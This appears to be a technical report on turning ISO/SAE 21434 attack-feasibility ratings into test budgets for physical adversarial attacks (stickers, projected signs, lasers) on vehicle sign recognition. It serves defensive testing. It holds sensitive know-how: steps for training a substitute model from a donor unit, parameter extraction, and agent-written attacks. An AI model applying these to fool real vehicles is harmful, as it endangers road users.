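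HEAVENS, an automotive risk-analysis method, leaves out elapsed time because its developers don't consider it a first-order factor. Röttgermann and colleagues agree, and propose setting the time points to half the sum of the other four factors. The resulting ratings matched those from HEAVENS in 189 of the 256 combinations of those four factors. Neither method measures time, however, so the agreement can't show that time is unimportant. An expert with public knowledge and a printer might need two weeks or five months to make a sticker work, depending on how well the perception system resists, while the other four factors would be the same in both cases.

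A sensible compromise for a perception test is to keep the standard's points for the official rating but also record the estimated number of days. If the estimate is between one and six months, the analyst should also calculate the total on the ISO/IEC scale and report both totals. The test limits should be based on the estimated number of days. An attack path estimated at 35 days allows 11 design rounds of three days each, whereas the six-month maximum for its level would allow 60.

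### Expertise as a class of method

A tester can't easily pretend to be less skilled. A specialist told to "act like a layman" will still notice when a pattern is too small or a colour has printed badly, so limiting the methods is more practical than asking the tester to act less skilled.

| Expertise (points) | Class of method | What the tester may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layman (0) | Copy a published pattern | Print it at the stated size and follow the instructions |
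| Proficient (3) | Run existing attack code | Supply new pictures, choose the target sign, change documented settings, repair the installation |
| Expert (6) | Write or adapt an attack for this system | Change what the software optimises, model the camera, account for tracking over several frames |
| Multiple experts (8) | Combine attacks from strictly different fields | For example, design a pattern and build an optical system to project it |

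The Common Criteria definitions support this division reasonably well. Laymen have no particular expertise, and proficient people are familiar with the security behaviour of the type of product. Experts also know the underlying algorithms and the techniques for defining new attacks, so proficient people and experts differ roughly as people who can run attack code differ from people who can write it. Adding people doesn't raise the level, since several proficient people still count as proficient.

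A layman's budget can include more than one pattern. Someone who finds six online can print all six, and the test should allow that as long as nobody redesigns them.

Expertise and time can substitute for each other, so the tester shouldn't set one without considering the other. If an expert could prepare an attack in a month, the ratings for the two factors add up to 10. If a proficient attacker could do the same by trial and error in five weeks, they add up to 20. The Common Criteria manual tells evaluators to use the combination with the lower total for exploitation, so the expert's month should set the rating here, even if the proficient attacker seems more typical.

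The second and third rows are the hardest to tell apart, because research code rarely works as delivered and someone who has to repair half of it is arguably writing an attack.

### Reproducing a published attack in 2023

An experiment by Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), reported in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, shows how much work this can take. They worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and had expertise in both AI and cybersecurity. They tried to reproduce GRAPHITE, a published attack on traffic-sign recognition that came with code, and then to make it work on a real sign. They used its white-box version, in which the attacker has full access to the model's parameters.

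GRAPHITE usually starts with a patch that covers the whole picture and adjusts it until the model classifies the sign as a different one chosen by the attacker. To make the patch robust, it tests each candidate on 100 copies of the picture with altered viewpoint and lighting. Once the patch works on 80% of the copies, the software removes the regions that contribute least and optimises again. It repeats this until the attack fails, then keeps the last patch that worked.

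Hamon and Junklewitz wrote their own version from the paper and the code. Several settings appeared only in the code, the paper didn't describe every step precisely, and they had to fix faults in the published software. They used the same model and public pictures of German signs as the original researchers, covering ten kinds of sign. The success rate is the share of altered pictures on which the patch still worked.

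| Version | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Original code | 77.53% |
| Own version, original alterations | 75.37% |
| Own version, no alterations | 68.44% |
| Own version, different alterations | 54.97% |

They reproduced the published result on a computer. The drop to 54.97% suggests that the patches were overfitted to one set of alterations.

They then simulated errors in making and viewing the patch. Changing the perspective alone reduced the success rate to 23%. When they rotated the patch by 5 degrees, shifted its colours, made the picture brighter and more saturated, and changed the perspective, the rate fell to 7%.

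For the physical trial, the researchers printed patches on ordinary A4 paper with an office printer and fixed them as accurately as they could to a real European stop sign in a laboratory. They then photographed the sign with a Canon camera. The attack coped fairly well with changes in lighting, but distance and angle had a strong effect, and in one pair of pictures a small camera adjustment determined whether it worked. The trial was qualitative, so it gives no success rate.

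They concluded that they could not establish a stable pipeline for producing robust physical patches in the limited time they had, even in a laboratory. They thought this should lower the threat assessment for such attacks at the time, especially since an attacker might achieve something similar by altering a sign at random.

The experiment is good evidence that having the code doesn't guarantee a working attack. It doesn't give an elapsed-time level, because Hamon and Junklewitz don't say how many days they spent. The 7% is also an average over many pairs of real and target signs, but results varied a lot between pairs and an attacker needs only one that works. An attacker who expected bright light and a steep angle could include them when optimising the patch, which would be the obvious next design round.

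### What coding agents change

More recent work confirms part of this and makes another part outdated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected software for defending image classifiers against adversarial images and had the same problem. They got the public code to run for 46 of 211 papers. Most of the rest still failed after a few hours of manual work, usually because of outdated libraries or missing instructions.

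They then gave AI agents the paper and code for each defence and asked them to write an attack that defeated it. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet defeated 75% of the defences that teachers had rewritten as clean exercises, but 13% of those in real research code. The best agent on real code reached 21%. These results are from March 2025 and the models are now several generations old, so the percentages are best read as a lower bound on what an attacker can get from an agent today.

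By July 2026, agents were rebuilding published methods without the original code. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) gave an agent only the text and data of four papers. The agent had to work out missing settings, write and run the program, and compare its results with the published ones. All twelve runs finished, and the agent matched all 158 results it had set out to reproduce.

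Those papers were about physics and dynamical systems, not attacks, and the agent itself chose the criteria for a match. But the task closely resembles filling in undocumented settings and repairing code, which took Hamon and Junklewitz so much time in the GRAPHITE work. Those steps probably take much less time now. Hans and Bilionis excluded physical experiments, so their results provide little evidence about printing a patch, placing it accurately or making it work from several angles.

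This changes where a test budget separates running code from writing it. The Common Criteria manual already states that attackers need less expertise when others have created and freely distributed easy tools. A proficient tester should therefore be allowed to use any coding agent sold to the public, and should record the model, the version and the amount spent. If the agent can adapt the attack to the vehicle without expert help, the attack path needs only a proficient attacker and loses 3 points.

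The effect on time can be much larger. If an agent saves the expert in the earlier example one week of programming, preparation takes 28 days instead of 35. The total drops from 24 to 11, and the feasibility rating rises from low to high.

### Knowledge as access to the model

The proposed mapping for knowledge uses the access classes common in machine-learning research.

| Knowledge (points) | Access | What the tester may use |
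| --- | --- | --- |
| Public (0) | Black-box | Outputs that anyone can observe on a donor unit, published documents, public models and pictures |
| Restricted (3) | Partial | Also what suppliers share under confidentiality agreements, such as camera data, the list of object classes or the type of model |
| Confidential (7) | Full | Also the exact design and the trained parameters |
| Strictly confidential (11) | Full, including defences | Also the training data and the thresholds of the plausibility checks |

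These are default entries, because the level depends on how well a company protects the information, not how useful it is. The Common Criteria manual describes restricted information as shared with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement. Information at the next level up is shared only within specific teams, and only a few individuals know information at the top level. If a manufacturer sends its trained parameters to three suppliers, the parameters are restricted at most, and the tester should get full access to them at 3 points.

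The manual also allows a value between 0 and 3 for a product that modifies a publicly available design. Such a value could fit a perception model that a company built by retraining a public one.

The terms "black-box" and "white-box" are too loose to serve as limits by themselves. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of attacks on traffic signs, describes black-box attackers as relying solely on the model's outputs, but also counts attacks designed on a stand-in for the target as black-box. It adds that researchers commonly use "gray-box" for attacks transferred from a known model to another one. A budget should therefore list what the tester can see. Seeing the speed limit on the dashboard gives a tester much less information than seeing a confidence score for every video frame, although many researchers would call both black-box.

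#### Substitute models

An attacker without access to the target can design the attack on a substitute model, which is a model they control that does the same job. The simplest substitute is a public sign detector. A closer one takes more work:

1. The attacker collects pictures of signs and shows them to a donor unit.
2. They record what the unit reports for each picture.
3. They train their own model to give the same answers.
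4. They design a pattern with full access to that model's parameters.
5. They try the pattern on the donor unit and revise it if it fails.

At one picture every ten seconds, a week is enough for 60,000 examples, which is more than many small sign classifiers need for training.

The approach works only if the attack transfers, meaning that a pattern designed on one model also fools another. Two studies report that this happens with signs. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) covers patterns that look like natural damage to a sign. They were designed on several substitute models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, two quite different types of image model, and tested on models the attack had not used. For most combinations of models, the patterns transferred better on average than three earlier physical attacks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic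 Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested altered stop and speed-limit signs in the physical world against six object detectors from different families, and described the results as promising for attacks on commercial systems.

An attack that transfers to a research model won't necessarily transfer to a car. The second study also mentions that commercial sign-recognition systems often have a spatial memory, so they can keep reporting a sign they have recognised even if later frames don't show it clearly. A sticker that hides a stop sign from a single-frame detector may fail against such a system, because one good view from a distance is enough. A tester who uses a substitute should therefore add tracking and memory if the donor unit appears to have them.

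Using several substitute models of different types also makes sense, because a pattern that fools only one may depend on a quirk of that model, much as the GRAPHITE patches depended on one set of alterations.

#### Donor units

An attacker can buy a donor unit on the parts market and at least query it. Cars of the same type normally run the same perception software, so what the attacker learns from one unit applies to the rest.

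Extracting information from a donor unit can make confidential knowledge unnecessary. Breier and Hou propose treating knowledge as public unless evidence shows that the attacker needs controlled information that they can't recover this way. They cite a voltage attack that copied all of a control unit's software in about three days, and equipment for such attacks starts at tens of dollars. They also note that side channels, such as power consumption, can expose the parameters of machine-learning models. A modern perception computer may protect its software much better than that control unit did, so a manufacturer should test the protection before assuming that an attacker can or can't extract the software.

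The sticker with 30 days of preparation shows the difference the route makes. It had 11 points with public knowledge, and the other rows apply only if the work still fits within a month.

| How the attacker gets a model to work on | Change in points | Total | Attack feasibility rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obtains the confidential parameters from inside the company | Knowledge +7 | 18 | Medium |
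| Extracts the parameters from a donor unit | Specialized equipment +4 | 15 | Medium |
| Builds or downloads a substitute | None | 11 | High |

If the substitute is good enough, keeping the real parameters secret adds nothing to the rating, because the attacker takes the easiest path. If extraction pushes the work past one month, the same jump in elapsed-time points raises the second row to 28 points, and its feasibility rating becomes very low.

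Manufacturers own the real model, so they can run the test twice with the same limits on time and method, once with only substitute models and once with full access. If the car resists both attacks, the result doesn't depend on secrecy. If it resists the substitute attack but fails with full access, its resistance lasts only until someone extracts the parameters or builds a better substitute. In that case, the manufacturer should rate the full-access attack as a separate path and look for evidence of how hard extraction is.

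## Limits on carrying out the attack: access and equipment

Once a pattern or device works on a donor unit, the attacker still has to get it in front of someone else's car. The last two factors, window of opportunity and equipment, cover this step. They determine most of the physical entries in a perception attack budget, such as how long the tester may stand at the sign and what kind of lamp they may bring. The levels and points below come from the standard, but the limits attached to them are proposals with illustrative numbers.

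### Which way the window points run

The window of opportunity scores 0 points when access is unlimited and 10 when it is difficult. Analysts can take more points to mean either that the attack requires more access (the need reading) or that access is harder to get (the scarcity reading).

Rating access by how long an attack needs it comes from the Common Criteria, the IT standard behind the approach. The Common Criteria manual rates access as easy if the attack needs it for less than a day, moderate if for less than a month, and difficult if for a month or more. This makes sense for a product in a locked server room, where every extra hour of access raises the chance of discovery.

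ISO/SAE 21434 keeps the level names and the points but describes the levels by availability, from an item the attacker can always reach to one they can hardly reach at all. Breier and Hou assign the levels in the same way:

| Attacker | Access to the component | Window (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | Own vehicle, no time limit | Unlimited (0) |
| Analyst with a donor unit | Unit from the parts market, no time limit | Unlimited (0) |
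| Workshop | Hours to days, with permission | Moderate (4) |
| Unauthorised third party | Minutes to hours | Difficult (10) |

The attacker with the least access gets the most points, so the scarcity reading is the right one for ISO/SAE 21434. Choosing the other would reverse the test limits:

| Window (points) | Time at the sign, scarcity reading | Time at the sign, need reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
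| Unlimited (0) | No limit | Little or none |
| Easy (1) | 30 minutes | Up to a day |
| Moderate (4) | 5 minutes | Up to a month |
| Difficult (10) | 1 minute | A month or more |

The readings also disagree about which attacks are hard. In both examples below, the other four factors add up to 11 points.

| Attack | Scarcity reading | Need reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusting a projector over three weeks beside an unwatched road | Easy; total 12, high | Moderate; total 15, medium |
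| Fixing a sticker in 20 seconds at a guarded checkpoint | Difficult; total 21, low | Easy; total 12, high |

Under the scarcity reading, more points for the window allow the tester less, whereas more points for the other four factors allow more days, better methods or better tools. A tester who could choose the window level would always choose unlimited access, because it adds no points and restricts nothing. The analyst should therefore fix the window based on where the attack happens, before setting the other factors.

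The location of the attack depends on the threat scenario. An attacker who doesn't care which car misses which stop sign will look for the least-watched sign, so easy access is realistic even if most signs are harder to reach. An attacker targeting a particular driver has to use the roads that driver takes, which may justify a moderate or difficult level.

Car owners are easy to overlook as attackers. Breier and Hou point out that an owner's attack on their own car matters when it endangers other people, for example by defeating a speed limiter. An owner who sticks a film over the camera so that the car misreads speed limits has an unlimited window of opportunity.

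### Minutes, metres and seconds

A level such as "moderate" becomes testable once it is split into five quantities. The sites in the first column are examples.

| Window (points) and site | Working time per visit | Placements | Closest approach to a moving car | Exposure per pass | Time before removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlimited (0), own car or private land | No limit | No limit | Contact | No limit | No limit |
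| Easy (1), quiet rural road | 30 minutes | 10 | 3 m | 10 seconds | 30 days |
| Moderate (4), ordinary street | 5 minutes | 3 | 10 m | 3 seconds | 2 days |
| Difficult (10), monitored junction | 1 minute | 1 | 30 m | 1 second | 2 hours |

Working time is the time the attacker spends within reach of the sign or on the road surface. Breier and Hou assign the "difficult" level to a third party even with minutes to hours available, because removing a control unit from a stranger's car and putting it back unnoticed is rarely practical in that time. Putting a sticker on a sign takes far less time, so their durations don't apply to signs.

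A placement is one complete installation. If the attacker watches a car pass and then moves the sticker, that counts as a second placement. Placements at the real site are separate from the outdoor trials in the elapsed-time table, which the attacker can hold on private land.

The distance limit applies only to moving cars and covers both the attacker and any device they operate. Anyone can walk up to a car parked on a street, so attacking a parked car is a separate attack path with its own window of opportunity.

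#### How long the car sees the attack

The exposure limit is for attacks that someone has to aim or switch on, such as a projected sign. A printed sticker stays in view for the whole approach at every level. In both cases, road speed also limits the exposure:

exposure = length of road over which the attack works ÷ speed

If an attack works from 40 m to 5 m before the sign, that length is 35 m:

| Speed | Exposure |
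| --- | --- |
| 30 km/h | 4.2 seconds |
| 50 km/h | 2.5 seconds |
| 80 km/h | 1.6 seconds |
| 110 km/h | 1.1 seconds |

The amount of exposure an attack needs depends on the car. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) estimates that a false stop sign must last about 2.5 seconds to stop a vehicle. With one defence in place, the attack's best result was a false sign lasting 0.2 seconds, achieved with a probability of 0.2%.

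That attack feeds false images into the car's internal network, so it doesn't show how long someone at the roadside could keep a false sign in view. But the 2.5 seconds depends mostly on how the car reacts to a sign, so a projected sign would probably have to stay in view for about as long. If so, the attack in the table could barely stop a car travelling at 50 km/h and would fail at 80 km/h.

It would also fail under the 1-second limit for difficult access, at any speed. Before adopting that limit, testers should therefore measure how long an attacker at the real site could hold a beam on the camera. If the attacker could do so for 3 seconds, a 1-second limit would determine the test result in advance.

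Hiding a real sign is harder. A car that remembers signs may need only one clear view of it, so the attack has to keep working for nearly the whole approach.

#### How long the artefact stays

The time before removal determines the conditions in which a failure counts. A sticker that stays up for 30 days will be exposed to rain, low sun and headlights, and the tester can count a failure in any of them. One that stays up for two hours has to work in the light and weather of those two hours, although the attacker can choose when they start. None of the five factors measures how many cars pass before the sticker is removed.

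The local road authority usually knows how often its crews inspect signs and how quickly they respond to reports of damage. Either figure would be better than the ones in the table.

### Distance as a stand-in for access

The tested distances that Kühr and colleagues used in place of the window of opportunity score as follows:

| Tested range | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Under 100 m | 0 |
| Under 10 m | 1 |
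| Under 1 m | 4 |
| Under 0.1 m | 10 |
| Remote | 10 |

Remote attacks score 10 here because the attacker must first break into the software that handles the images. That obstacle is real, but it belongs to the earlier steps of the attack path, and analysts usually treat remote access as easy to get.

These distances follow the scarcity reading, since few attackers can get within 10 cm of a stranger's camera. They don't work as test limits, however, because they would let the attacker with the scarcest access hold a lamp against the lens but would keep the attacker with unlimited access many metres away.

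Distance also doesn't measure the difficult part of a sticker attack, which is that the attacker has to stand at the sign and touch it. One of the sticker attacks scores 0 because the car can be in the "under 100 m" class of distances from the sign when the sticker works.

#### Which attacks rated high and low

The study's text gives 35 rated attack papers, but its results table lists 38. The table's count fits the survey's total of 42 security papers, 4 of which deal only with defences. Of the 38 papers, 13 have a high risk value (4 or 5), 12 a medium one (3) and 13 a low one (1 or 2).

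| Attack | Equipment | Tested range | Risk value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images on an electronic display | Multiple bespoke | Under 100 m | 1 |
| 3D-printed object | Specialized | Under 1 m | 1 |
| Sound that disturbs a movable lens | Bespoke | Under 0.1 m | 1 |
| Stickers against object detectors | Specialized | Under 100 m | 2 |
| Blinding a car's camera with light | Standard | Under 10 m | 4 |
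| Invisible infrared light | Specialized | Under 10 m | 5 |
| Laser aimed at traffic lights | Specialized | Under 100 m | 5 |
| Projected images (two papers) | Specialized | Under 10 m | 5 |

Attacks with light are mostly rated as high risks, while attacks with printed or built objects are rated low or medium. Much of this difference comes from the knowledge factor, so it does not show that stickers are harder than lasers. Kühr and colleagues give black-box attacks 0 points for knowledge, grey-box attacks 5 and white-box attacks 11. Many of the printed attacks were white-box, and an attack with those 11 points needs only 3 more to drop out of the high feasibility band.

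Researchers often choose white-box access for convenience, but an attacker with a good substitute model could manage without it. The scores apply to the attack as carried out in the original experiment, and there may be an easier way to get the same effect.

Leaving out elapsed time has the opposite effect. The projected-image attacks score 0 for knowledge, 4 for equipment, 1 for distance and 6 for expertise, a total of 11. Adding the standard's time points gives very different results:

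| Preparation time | Total | Attack feasibility rating | Risk value if the impact is severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left out | 11 | High | 5 |
| At most 1 week | 12 | High | 5 |
| At most 1 month | 15 | Medium | 4 |
| At most 6 months | 28 | Very low | 2 |

Leaving time out is partly justified, because every camera of a given type has the same hardware weakness, so attackers only have to find it once. But this reasoning applies much better to later attackers than to the first, who still has to build the projection and make it work.

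#### A misplaced bracket in the risk formula

The first version of the study also has an error in its risk formula. With impact I and feasibility F each numbered from 1 to 4, it prints:

R = max(round(I × F ÷ 16) × 5, 1)

The fraction is never more than 1, so rounding it gives 0 or 1, and the formula can only produce a risk value of 5 or 1. The multiplication by 5 belongs inside the rounding:

R = max(round(I × F ÷ 16 × 5), 1)

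For major impact (3) and medium feasibility (3), the printed formula gives 5, while the corrected one gives 2.8, which rounds to 3. The corrected formula reproduces every cell of the risk matrix in the study's appendix, provided halves round up. Severe impact with low feasibility comes to exactly 2.5, which the matrix lists as 3, but some programming languages round 2.5 to 2.

The results table contains risk values of 2, 3 and 4, so the ratings can't have come from the formula as printed. Anyone who copies that formula into a spreadsheet will get wrong values.

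Even the corrected formula differs from the standard's example matrix in two cells. It gives a risk value of 1 instead of 2 for both a moderate impact with low feasibility and a severe impact with very low feasibility. The severe case is more serious, because a risk value of 1 lets a manufacturer skip much of the testing.

### Estimating the window by simulation

Analysts usually choose the window-of-opportunity level by judgement, and Breier and Hou cite industry research that identifies it as a factor analysts understand very differently. In *WOLVES*, Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to replace that judgement with what they describe as the first simulation-based framework for quantifying the window of opportunity in a TARA.

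The method estimates the probability that an attack on a given vehicle technology succeeds, using prior and likelihood information. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is an estimate made before seeing the data, and the likelihood measures how well the data fit each possible answer. The method is meant for cases where historical incident data are hard to find. The case study has one attacker and one target connected by Bluetooth, in two scenarios on different UK motorways.

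Much of the same team had earlier built a framework for such simulations. Jayaratne, Kamtam and colleagues (2024), in *A simulation framework for automotive cybersecurity risk assessment*, joined a traffic simulator to a network simulator. Each car in the simulated traffic is also a radio node in the network, and the two programs exchange information continuously. The team used the framework to study impact, specifically how a remote attack on one car could disrupt the traffic around it.

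The idea also applies fairly well to a roadside emitter. A Bluetooth attacker and someone with a projector both need the target to stay within range long enough, and traffic determines how often that happens. The exposure table above assumes one constant speed and a clear view. A simulation could include queues, lane changes and lorries that block the beam, then report the share of passing cars exposed for at least 2.5 seconds.

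The radio part of the model would have to be removed. Light needs a clear line to the sensor and has to arrive from the right direction, so a projector's range can't be estimated from a Bluetooth range. *WOLVES* offers a method for such attacks, but its motorway results shouldn't be used in a perception test.

A traffic simulator would help less with stickers. The attacker and the victim's car never have to be in the same place at the same time, and the sticker will be visible to nearly every car that passes the sign. Access is limited only during the minutes when the attacker is at the sign, because a pedestrian, a resident or a police car might come past. Traffic simulators aren't built to model that, so counting passers-by at the junction for an afternoon would probably be more useful.

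An analyst must also decide which access level the simulation result corresponds to. If 20% of passes give enough exposure, for example, calling that moderate rather than easy access changes the score by 3 points.

### Equipment as classes of artefact and device

Equipment is the easier factor to map because its levels already describe things people buy or build. Ansys' *Risk Graph*, a help page for a risk-analysis tool, quotes definitions of the upper levels. Bespoke equipment isn't readily available to the public because it must be specially produced, its distribution is controlled, or it is very expensive. "Multiple bespoke" means that different steps of the attack need different types of bespoke equipment. The page's examples of specialized equipment include costly workshop diagnosis devices.

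| Equipment (points) | Artefacts | Devices | Price per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard (0) | Household prints on paper or card, tape, spray paint | Torches, phone and tablet screens, mirrors | Up to €200 |
| Specialized (4) | Professional sign vinyl, retroreflective film, large-format prints, 3D prints | Projectors, lasers and programmable lamps on open sale | Up to €5,000 |
| Bespoke (7) | Materials made to order | Electronics built to spoof one type of sensor | Up to €50,000 |
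| Multiple bespoke (9) | Several kinds of made-to-order material | Different purpose-built devices for different steps | Up to €50,000 each |

The ratings by Kühr and colleagues broadly support the division. They rate both projector attacks as specialized. Of the seven attacks that use flickering or pulsed light to put stripes in the camera image, they rate six as bespoke and one as specialized. Lasers are less clear, since one laser attack needed specialized equipment and another only standard equipment. That difference seems right, because laser pointers and laboratory lasers are very different equipment.

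The table therefore doesn't set a limit on emitter power. A sensible rule is to allow the most powerful product a private buyer can legally get at that level, and to write its rated output into the budget. If safety rules at the proving ground require a weaker emitter, testers should report that a real attacker could use more light than they did.

#### Price and availability

Inexpensive equipment can still be rated as specialized rather than standard. Breier and Hou give this rating to even the cheapest voltage-attack equipment and to electromagnetic pulse equipment that starts at a few hundred US dollars. ISO/IEC 18045 likewise puts comparable laboratory tools in the specialized category.

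If a device's price, availability and the work needed to build it put it in different rows, it should go in the highest. A €30 circuit is bespoke if someone has to design it for one lidar model. A cheap transmitter that shops may sell only to licensed users is also bespoke, at least in countries that enforce the rule.

Combining tools can also raise the equipment level. Under the definitions that Ansys quotes, equipment is bespoke if distinct steps of the attack need clearly different test benches of specialized equipment. If one step needs an optical bench to tune a projector and another needs a radar test bench, the path scores 7, although each bench alone would score 4. This is an exception to taking the highest level across the steps, similar to the one for multiple experts.

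#### When a kit goes on sale

Whether equipment counts as bespoke depends as much on its availability as on the device itself. Suppose a research group builds a lamp that flickers in time with a car camera. The lamp is bespoke because nobody can buy one. If a company later sells the same lamp as a kit that anyone with the money can get within days, it becomes specialized.

The change in equipment saves only 3 points, but a kit usually comes with instructions, which reduce the time and skill an attacker needs as well:

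| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total and rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert who builds the lamp | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 18, medium |
| Expert who buys the kit and still needs a month | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 15, medium |
| Proficient follower with kit and instructions | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9, high |

Software can move down from the bespoke category in the same way. The definition of bespoke equipment cites very sophisticated software as an example of something specially produced, but that description hardly fits any more if a publicly available coding agent can write the program in an afternoon.

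The equipment limit in a budget should include a date, because "specialized equipment" may cover different devices a year later. Another laboratory can check a limit such as "any projector on open sale for up to €5,000 in December 2026".

#### A limit on area

Equipment and working time together can limit the size of a sticker. Suppose the attacker has a household printer that takes A4 paper, and the attacker needs 30 seconds to attach each sheet. A stop sign 60 cm wide has an area of about 0.30 m², and an A4 sheet covers about 0.06 m².

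| Window | Working time | Sheets | Largest printed area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difficult | 1 minute | 2 | 0.12 m², about 40% of the sign |
| Moderate | 5 minutes | 10 | The whole sign |
| Easy | 30 minutes | 60 | The whole sign |

Professional vinyl changes only the first row. The attacker can cut it to the shape of the sign and apply it in one piece, and if that takes a minute, they can cover the whole sign even with difficult access. The vinyl adds 4 points and more than doubles the area they can cover at that access level. At the other two levels, it may improve the colours or the durability but not the size. Testers should check both times with a stopwatch and a spare sign, because someone applying a large sheet of vinyl in the wind may need much longer than a minute.

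## From a target rating to a set of tests

A test engineer with limits for every level still has to decide which levels to combine. An expert with a month to prepare and five minutes at the sign is one possible attacker, and a layman with a can of spray paint is another. The manufacturer's target rating determines which of these attackers the car must withstand.

That rating is called targeted attack feasibility (TAF). The term comes from ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a companion document to ISO/SAE 21434, whose 2021 edition has no term for the rating. PAS 8475 also develops the older idea of cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs).

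### Strength of controls and rigour of work

*Overview of PAS 8475* (Lightman) describes TAF as the attack feasibility rating expected of an item or component once its security controls are in place. Manufacturers need it after the TARA, when they have decided to reduce a risk. Krzeszewski (2024) explains in *Updates on Activities in PWI 8475 CAL/TAF PAS* that engineers then have to specify how strong the countermeasures should be and know when they are strong enough. The draft he described has three levels, with attack feasibility falling to medium at TAF 1, low at TAF 2 and very low at TAF 3.

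The target feasibility rating and the impact together determine the remaining risk. In the stop-sign example, a follower with a finished pattern scored 11 points, which means high feasibility. Combined with severe impact, that gives a risk value of 5. TAF 1 would lower the risk value to 4, TAF 2 to 3 and TAF 3 to 2. A manufacturer that wants a risk value of 3 would choose TAF 2, unless it can lower the impact instead, for example by making the car slow down at every junction.

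A CAL describes how thoroughly engineers work, regardless of the attacker's strength. The 2021 edition has four levels and the draft has three: basic, intermediate and advanced. *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) explains that engineers determine a CAL for each cybersecurity goal from its impact rating and attack vector. The requirements under that goal inherit its CAL, and each component takes the highest CAL among its requirements.

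| | CAL | TAF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it sets | Rigour of the engineering work | Strength of the security controls |
| Assigned to | A cybersecurity goal | A threat scenario whose risk the manufacturer wants to reduce |
| Effect on a perception test | How many kinds of test, how testers derive the cases, who checks the work | How capable an attacker the car must withstand |

In *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, Wooderson (2025) explains that a higher CAL can, for example, add kinds of test, such as penetration testing or feeding a component random inputs, and more ways of deriving test cases. He also proposes that CAL 1 should require no cybersecurity assessment, CAL 2 an assessor from outside the team, and CAL 3 an assessor from outside the department. None of these requirements sets a physical limit on the attack, such as the maximum size of a sticker.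 A camera could have a high CAL and a modest TAF, so that independent assessors would check carefully that it withstands a fairly weak attacker.

The opposite combination is more likely for perception. The standard's example gives physical attacks the lowest CALs, so a camera may need TAF 3 while its CAL requires little testing. Breier and Hou conclude that an attack path can need dedicated tests even when the CAL is low.

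#### Status in December 2026

ISO and SAE had not published PAS 8475 by early December 2026. *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*, a list kept by the UK standards body BSI, shows it at the approval stage. The list also shows that the companion report on verification and validation, TR 8477, was published on 25 November 2026. DIN, the German standards body, sells the July 2026 edition of the PAS 8475 draft (*ISO/SAE DPAS 8475*, 2026).

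The publication date has slipped more than once. Krzeszewski expected October 2025, and Wooderson later expected the first quarter of 2026. The descriptions of TAF here come from presentations about drafts, so details such as the level numbers may change. TAF is due to appear only in an informative annex, so manufacturers will not have to use it.

#### What a supplier needs besides the target

One purpose of TAF is to let a customer tell a supplier what it needs without sharing its whole design. In Lightman's example, a customer orders a component that will sit behind a secure gateway. The customer gives the supplier TAF 1 for the component's communication pathway but doesn't disclose the surrounding architecture.

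This works less well for a camera. Suppose a supplier receives only "TAF 2". If it assumes that attackers have difficult access to road signs, the window of opportunity adds 10 points, and an expert with a month to prepare reaches 20 before equipment is counted. The attack's feasibility is then already rated low, so the supplier leaves it out. If the customer had a quiet rural road in mind, the window adds only 1 point and the same expert scores 11, well within the range the camera must withstand. The customer should therefore specify the window level along with the target.

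### Working backwards from the target

A target of low means no attack needing 19 points or fewer may succeed, because such an attack would be rated medium or high. The limit is 13 points for TAF 1 and 24 for TAF 3.

The limit permits a large number of attackers. Counting every combination of levels in the 2021 table gives the following numbers of attacker profiles:

| Elapsed time | High (0–13) | Medium (14–19) | Low (20–24) | Very low (25 or more) |
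| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most 1 day | 68 | 79 | 57 | 52 |
| At most 1 week | 57 | 75 | 62 | 62 |
| At most 1 month | 28 | 65 | 67 | 96 |
| At most 6 months | 0 | 2 | 17 | 237 |
| Longer | 0 | 1 | 8 | 247 |
| All 1,280 profiles | 153 | 222 | 211 | 694 |

A car with a target rating of low has to withstand the 153 profiles rated high and the 222 rated medium, 375 in total. These are counts of combinations in a table, so they don't indicate how common each kind of attacker is.

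Only three of the 375 involve more than a month of preparation, and all three describe a layman with public information and standard equipment. A target of low therefore amounts roughly to withstanding one month of skilled work. A proficient attacker who needs five weeks scores at least 20 and falls outside the test, even if they use only a household printer and have unlimited access. A manufacturer that finds this too lenient can give its testers more time than the target requires, and probably should when the impact is severe.

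### Path dominance

Nobody can run 375 separate tests, but most of them would be redundant and can be removed using what Breier and Hou call dominance. One attack path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage scenarios and doesn't need a higher level in any of the five factors. The dominated path can't raise the risk as long as the path that dominates it exists.

Their definition is based on levels rather than points, so an analyst can apply it before rating anything, and the result doesn't depend on which points table the analyst uses. In one of their examples, an attacker could read a secret key through an open debug port or work it out by measuring the chip's power consumption. The debug port is the easier path, so it dominates. Breier and Hou call this dominance remediable because the manufacturer can close the port, after which the power measurement may become the easiest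 path left. They call dominance inherent when no control within the item can remove the easier path, or when the manufacturer has already decided to retain that path's risk.

A layman can put a bin bag over a stop sign in a minute, without any knowledge of the perception model, and the bag hides the sign from every camera. If the only damage scenario is that the car enters the junction without stopping, the bag has the same effect as an adversarial patch that hides the sign, and it is easier to use. Testers should try the bag first, because a car that fails to stop will need a different remedy, such as a map of stop signs, before its resistance to patches matters much. The bag can't replace a pattern that makes the car read a 30 km/h limit as 80, because covering the sign can't cause that misreading.

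### Maximal profiles

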